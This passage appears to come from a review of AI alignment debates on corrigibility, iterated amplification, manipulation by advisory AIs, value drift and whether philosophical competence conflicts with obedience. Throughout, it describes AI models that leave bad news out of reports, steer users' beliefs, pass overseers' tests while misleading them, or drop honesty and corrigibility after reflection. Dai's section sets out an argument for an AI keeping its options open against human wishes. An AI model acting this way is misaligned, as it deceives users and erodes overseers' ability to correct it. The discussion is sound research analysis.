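Christiano starts with an agent that tries to satisfy its user's short-term preferences, which include staying in control. The user wants help finding out whether they built the right AI, fixing any mistakes, staying informed about what the AI is doing, and making sure that later AI systems give the same help. An agent that cares about these preferences will try to be corrigible, even if nobody programmed corrigibility separately. If the user wants it to be more corrigible than it is, the agent has misunderstood the user's preferences and has a reason to correct the misunderstanding.

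Corrigibility would make some errors shrink in iterated amplification. Suppose A[5] tends to leave bad news out of its reports to H. If it is otherwise corrigible, it will help H find examples of the habit, and H can use them to train A[6] to report more fully. Christiano describes corrigibility as a "broad basin of attraction" around acceptable outcomes. If that is right, builders could copy some of H's judgment inexactly, as long as they started inside the basin and avoided anything that could knock a model out of it.

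Let c be a model's departure from full corrigibility. Suppose that when c is below 0.3, H and the model together remove half of it in each round. Above 0.3, the model misleads H so often that c grows by half in each round. Each distillation also adds 0.05. Starting from zero, c rises to 0.10 and stays there. If a bad round pushed c to 0.25, it would fall back to 0.10, but if one pushed it to 0.35, it would reach about 0.58 a round later and keep rising. In the earlier formula for compounding errors, k is 0.5 inside this basin, where c is below 0.3, and 1.5 outside it.

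These numbers are invented and apply only to corrigibility. In the drifting-weight example, a model's weight on principles could rise by 0.01 a round and reach 0.70 after 20 rounds while c stayed at 0.10. The hope is that A[20] would help lower the weight again once somebody noticed the drift.

One commenter compares a corrigible system to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers can fix almost any mistake in its programs as long as the part that receives updates still works. If they accidentally upload something that breaks that part, they can no longer correct the probe. Repair also depends on the engineers noticing that the probe is off course.

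Other critics doubt that models would move towards corrigibility at all. Training could push them that way if developers could measure corrigibility, but much of it concerns motives, which are hard to measure. A model's goals might also change as it learns and reflects. A defender of Christiano's view replied that any AI could have this problem. An AI trained to make money, for instance, might make itself love its work to be more effective, and end up working constantly for no pay. The critic agreed that the problem was general, but had thought the basin of attraction was meant to solve it.

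It may be possible to specify corrigibility directly. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five goals: deferring to people, preserving their access to an off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. The goals are strictly ranked, so no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. Nayebi proves that such an agent is corrigible in a simple game about whether to let a person switch it off, and extends the guarantees to many steps. But A[11] could meet all five goals and still give the opposite of H's verdict on the scanned copy, because it sincerely believes its answer.

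### The valet and the photo albums

Armstrong, in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), asks what it would take to keep a person in control. In his example, an ageing billionaire wants to look through the family photo albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews. He won't have time to see everything, so his valet could influence the will by choosing which photos go on top. A better valet would ask what criteria the billionaire wants to use and then bring a representative selection.

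In Armstrong's harder version of the case, the billionaire claims to care only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? The billionaire may also be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is wrong about what he was like then. It's unclear whether the valet should serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he thinks he was.

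In another version, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. His ideas are so vague that many different lessons would fit them. Which charity he chooses may depend on whether the valet talks about administrative costs, health or animals.

Armstrong concludes that a list of forbidden methods can't define corrigibility, because an AI might avoid threats, lies and emotional abuse and still be able to convince anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. He thinks people would have to compare what the AI led them to believe with what they should ideally have come to believe. To do that, the AI would need to do almost all the work of figuring out human values, and after that corrigibility would add little. For the copy question, the ideal would be the verdict H would reach after long reflection, which is what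 people were hoping the AI would help them find.

Christiano replied that people could ask the AI what it is trying to do. If it told him it was trying to get him to believe something, he would tell it not to influence his beliefs in ways he didn't endorse, and a corrigible AI would stop. If it answered dishonestly, he could ask related questions until he noticed an inconsistency, so the AI would need an elaborate set of consistent lies to avoid being caught. He thought a series of such tests could separate an AI that behaves corrigibly from one that is working hard to undermine people's understanding, with no unclear cases in between.

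Armstrong thought this was better than other versions of corrigibility he had seen, but pointed out that true answers can easily mislead. An AI that was arranging the albums could say, perhaps without lying, that it was helping the billionaire write his will as well as possible.

Shah, like Christiano, judged the charity case by the AI's motives. Talking about administrative costs is corrigible if the AI does it because it has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, but not if it does it because such costs make charities easier for it to evaluate. Ideally, the AI would describe the different ways it could persuade the billionaire and ask which he would endorse. Shah agreed that corrigibility would be hard to test in a case like this.

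Dai then described an AI that could pass Christiano's test and still do damage. The AI openly suggests discussing whether the user should value X, and offers the most important arguments on both sides. It is completely honest, but it gives some types of argument too much weight, and its attempt to make the arguments easy to understand also happens to make them very convincing. The user asks many questions, finds nothing wrong, and ends up with a mistaken belief.

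A[11] fits this description closely, since it has no hidden purpose for H to uncover. H could still find the error by asking how strong the intuition about Oslo and Lima would have to be to change A[11]'s verdict, because A[11] would truthfully give a higher figure than H's own. So a corrigible model makes this error easy to find for someone who already suspects it.

### Correctable by whom?

Dai also asked whether the AI should be corrigible to the original user or the current one. Christiano answered that it must be the current user, because otherwise there would be no basin of attraction. Once the AI has persuaded the user of something false, nobody is pushing the AI back towards the original belief. But the AI can influence the current user's views, and so move the basin.

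Suppose that h is the weight H puts on principles and m is the model's weight. Both start at 0.50. In each round, H's corrections close half of the gap between them, H moves a tenth of the way towards the model after reading its arguments, and distillation adds 0.01 to the model's weight:

m[n+1] = m[n] − 0.5(m[n] − h[n]) + 0.01

h[n+1] = h[n] + 0.1(m[n] − h[n])

The gap settles at 0.01/0.6, or about 0.017. Anyone who compared the model with H would find a small difference that never grew. But H's own weight rises by about 0.0017 a round. After a little over 60 rounds, the weight passes 0.60, and H also says that the copy is the woman.

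If H's weight had stayed at 0.50, the model's weight would never have exceeded 0.52. Researchers could get the same protection by correcting every model against H's original answers, but this would also undo any changes H had made for good reasons.

Christiano accepted that an AI could change its user's values. He wanted it to do so in the way the user wanted, so that people would be no worse off than if they had reflected normally. It could be careful about irreversible commitments, as a person would be. He also doubted that AI was unusual in changing people's values. New kinds of jobs, compulsory schooling, weaker family ties and the decline of religion have done so over the last few centuries, and he found it plausible that these changes were larger and less welcome than those AI will cause.

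Dai worried that small errors in the AI's understanding of how people want their values to change could compound. People may also have only a vague idea of what they want, so the AI's habits would largely decide the result. He wanted an AI that was as competent in philosophy as in science, technology and persuasion, though not necessarily one that never made moral mistakes. He wasn't sure that being cautious about values would work while everything else was changing very fast. Christiano agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve these problems, but considered them significantly less pressing than corrigibility.

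Armstrong thought weaker forms of corrigibility could still be useful in AIs that advise people while they work out what they value. He was developing several techniques, such as making an AI indifferent to certain ways of influencing people and having other AIs expose what it leaves out. At best, he expected them to turn manipulation into a random walk. That could help a lot, because random shifts partly cancel out.

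### Could people solve metaphilosophy afterwards?

In another exchange, Dai compared corrigibility with two designs that might be able to undo such changes. One is an AI with a solution to metaphilosophy, and the other is the hybrid design described earlier, which takes its values from idealized people who reflect in a safe environment. Both have a standard apart from what the user currently thinks, so either could, once powerful enough, reverse the corruption of its user's values, perhaps by superhuman persuasion. Shah asked why an overseer and a corrigible AI couldn't develop one of these designs together, which should be easier than doing it without the AI.

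Dai answered that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time AI reaches human level, he expected AI to be of little help, especially compared with how much it would speed up technology. Shah replied that if metaphilosophy is too hard for AI, that isn't a reason for people to work on it now. Dai could also have meant that AI won't be able to help because people haven't tried, but Shah saw no argument for that. He thought people could tell the AI that they care about the problem but had more urgent things to do first.

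Technology already advances faster than philosophy, so Shah thought the relevant question was whether AI would make the gap grow faster. Suppose new technology raises ten philosophical questions a year and people settle eight, which adds two to the backlog. If AI makes technology advance ten times faster and philosophy five times faster, the backlog grows by 60 a year. If it makes both advance ten times faster, the backlog grows by 20 a year, but people still settle eight out of every ten questions.

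Shah guessed that AI might even narrow the gap between philosophy and technology, because humans are only just capable of philosophical progress and there may be more room for improvement there. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong. Dai expected the opposite, partly because experiments can keep technical research on track and partly because companies will probably spend more on improving technical ability, which is in greater demand.

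Dai also argued that people should start on the hybrid design early, because any corruption of values before the switch probably won't be undone. The drifting H shows how the corruption could persist. Suppose a sound theory of philosophical reasoning arrives in round 70 and implies that H's original weighting was better. A corrigible AI would present the theory, but the correction would depend on H accepting it, and H would now judge it with the new weighting.

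It might still be possible to restore the old values. People sometimes give up a belief when they learn how they acquired it. If the project had kept a record of what H read, and H learned from it that the copies almost always presented the principle before the case of Oslo and Lima, H might start to distrust the new verdict. Shah said that whether corruption could be reversed depended on the earlier disagreement about whether a corrigible AI can help with hard philosophical problems.

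Dai didn't oppose work on corrigibility. He objected to endorsements so strong that they would discourage people from exploring the alternatives.

### What can't wait

Carlsmith also favours leaving much of the philosophy until later. A good future probably depends on getting questions about consciousness, ethics and decision theory right, but he thinks people need to take the next few steps well, and don't have to answer those questions now or even know how they eventually will.

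The first step is to build AIs that don't go rogue. Seeing that an AI shouldn't kill everyone, escape from its developers' control or lie about its motives doesn't require subtle philosophy. If such an AI is unsure about a philosophical question, it can often just ask. It could also help with experimental alignment research and, more controversially, with a lot of research that experiments can't easily check, such as arguments that a new system is safe.

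People could then use these AIs to work on questions that require a more human way of thinking. Carlsmith suggests the AIs could help build successors that reason more like people, create computer emulations of human brains, or find ways for ordinary human thinking to play the central role. The copy question looks like it could wait until then. But if people started emulating brains to answer it, it would become urgent, because the emulated people would want to know whether they still owned their property.

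Carlsmith makes an exception for manipulation. From the start, advanced AIs will be in a position to manipulate people, including the researchers they help with alignment and brain emulation. They will often face cases unlike anything in human experience, because they will be able to predict and control people's reactions far better than a parent or an advertiser can.

An AI may not be able to ask for guidance in these cases. It may have no time to ask, or no way to explain the situation to a person, such as when it is deciding whether an interaction involving a million bots counts as manipulation. The wording of its question may also determine the answer, as it often did for the philosophers in the wording experiment. An AI that knew this couldn't find out what H thinks by asking once, since it would be choosing the answer along with the wording. It could ask both ways and show H the difference,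 but H would then have to decide which description was fair, probably with the AI's help.

Cases besides manipulation may also be urgent. Carlsmith mentions honesty, and early decisions about space colonization and about governing the world after very capable AI arrives, where mistakes could become permanent.

In 2026, Forethought interviewed Dai about whether people need to solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future. The interview also covers AI superpersuasion and "illegible problems", crucially important issues that hardly anyone is aware of. Such problems would be difficult for Carlsmith's plan, because people can't deliberately postpone a question they don't know exists.

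### Does training for obedience distort philosophy?

If people are going to rely on AIs for philosophy later, those AIs have to be competent at it as well as obedient. Dai used to hope for AIs that were both, but he has more recently argued that philosophical competence and obedience conflict.

Dai's argument begins with metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Its main questions are unsettled, so a competent thinker should be uncertain about them. On some of the open views, an AI might be wrong to follow human wishes. If there are objective moral truths, the AI should perhaps follow those truths when people are mistaken. If an agent's real values are the ones it would hold after reflection, the AI's real values may differ from anyone else's. Dai thinks a competent person in this position would build up generally useful resources, try to avoid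 moral catastrophes, and postpone the decision. A competent AI would seem to have the same reasons to keep its options open.

Training that makes an AI certain it should serve people could therefore suppress or distort its reasoning. The AI might come to deny that moral truths exist, since that view fits best with being sure that obedience isn't wrong. It might express uncertainty about ethics in general but avoid applying it to its own values, or it might hide its doubts. Dai sees a similar conflict with corrigibility, because a corrigible AI would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important things.

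The distortion could spread to questions that seem unrelated to obedience. Suppose developers ask whether a new copy of an AI inherits the old one's duty to follow its overseers, and reward only the answer "yes". The model might learn that copies always inherit obligations. If H then asked whether the scanned copy owes the woman's debts, the model would say yes because of its training on obedience, rather than any fact about her.

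Dai had only recently thought of this argument and was unsure how much it should change his views. One commenter suggested that it assumes a single AI with a sense of self. Developers could instead have one system do philosophical research, another use the results to plan on people's behalf, and a third only follow instructions. The commenter wasn't sure whether this would remove the conflict. In a related discussion, someone else expected an aligned AI to be a corrigible assistant with no philosophical views of its own that it wanted to act on.

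Iterated amplification already partly separates the roles, because the copies answer questions and H decides what to do. But one model gives all the answers, so training that affects its views on obedience can also affect its other answers. Dai's argument that uncertainty leads to disobedience is less secure. A judge may doubt that a law is just and still apply it, and an AI unsure about ethics could treat its own fallibility as a reason to accept correction. Developers could reduce the distortion by rewarding obedient behaviour without rewarding any particular belief about whether obedience is right, though it isn't clear how well training can separate the two.

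Conversely, philosophical reasoning could make an obedient AI less obedient. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad consider arguments that people should distrust their moral beliefs because evolution shaped those beliefs for survival rather than truth. Following these arguments would drastically change human values. Dale and Saad think an AI that became unaligned in response to them would probably be vulnerable to other alignment failures too. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI committed to honesty that decides on reflection that honesty is misguided or less important than something else, and starts to deceive people.

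An argument against corrigibility could have the same effect. Accepting one would be worse than making an ordinary philosophical error because it would damage the means of correcting errors. Developers could train the model to ignore such arguments, but that would teach it to dismiss some arguments because of their conclusions.

### How wise do the overseers have to be?

Alex Zhu, who has written about Christiano's approach, argues that metaphilosophical competence can't be separated from alignment. He imagines a button that makes one person a million billion times more powerful. That person already has human values but might still cause a disaster. They could fall into what Zhu calls an epistemic pit, a wrong conclusion that takes a huge or infinite amount of time to abandon, or do something irreversible before learning better. Zhu's weakly held intuition was that fewer than 100 people alive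 would have a better than even chance of avoiding an irreversible catastrophe.

One commenter found this hard to understand. They thought more than 1% of people would use the power to let humanity go on deliberating as it does today, and that many of them would also take easy precautions such as preventing nuclear war. Zhu conceded that empowering the hundredth-best person would probably be better than the status quo, about which he was also pessimistic. But he thought that if a religious leader gained this much power, the whole world would probably stay religious forever.

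Another commenter asked how anyone could recognize an epistemic pit from the inside, since people also hold on to correct conclusions for a long time. Zhu replied that this was what sound metaphilosophical principles would be for. Someone else pointed out that the hard part might be finding a person with a good enough starting point. If only a few percent of people could safely direct a very powerful AI, the project would need a reliable way to choose H. But judging a candidate's philosophical competence is difficult for the same reasons that judging a philosophical argument is.

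In a related argument, Zhu accepted that a corrigible superintelligence would probably improve people's lives and avoid killing them, but said it might also help them settle into permanent bliss before they thought about animal suffering. A critic answered that if the AI is corrigible and only moderately smarter than people, the outcome depends mostly on the competence of the people in charge. They could limit the AI's power, have it explain its plans, and use it to stabilize the world while they did more philosophy themselves.

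Zhu agreed with most of this and revised his essay. Limiting the AI's power now seemed more practical to him. But he found it hard to imagine an AI that understood people well enough to be corrigible and was superhumanly good at engineering or global strategy without also being superhumanly persuasive.

Overseers can hold an AI back even when nobody manipulates them. In a story by Conitzer, humans aligned with ants help with tasks that ants understand, such as building bridges and defending the colony, but this form of alignment prevents the humans from investigating the world scientifically. The ants can't correct the problem because they have no concept of science. Similarly, H might reject a good account of personal identity because it relied on an idea that H couldn't grasp.

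H has an advantage over the ants, since copies of the model can break an unfamiliar idea into steps and try another explanation if the first one fails. But if the copies share a bias about personal identity, that bias will affect which explanations they offer H.
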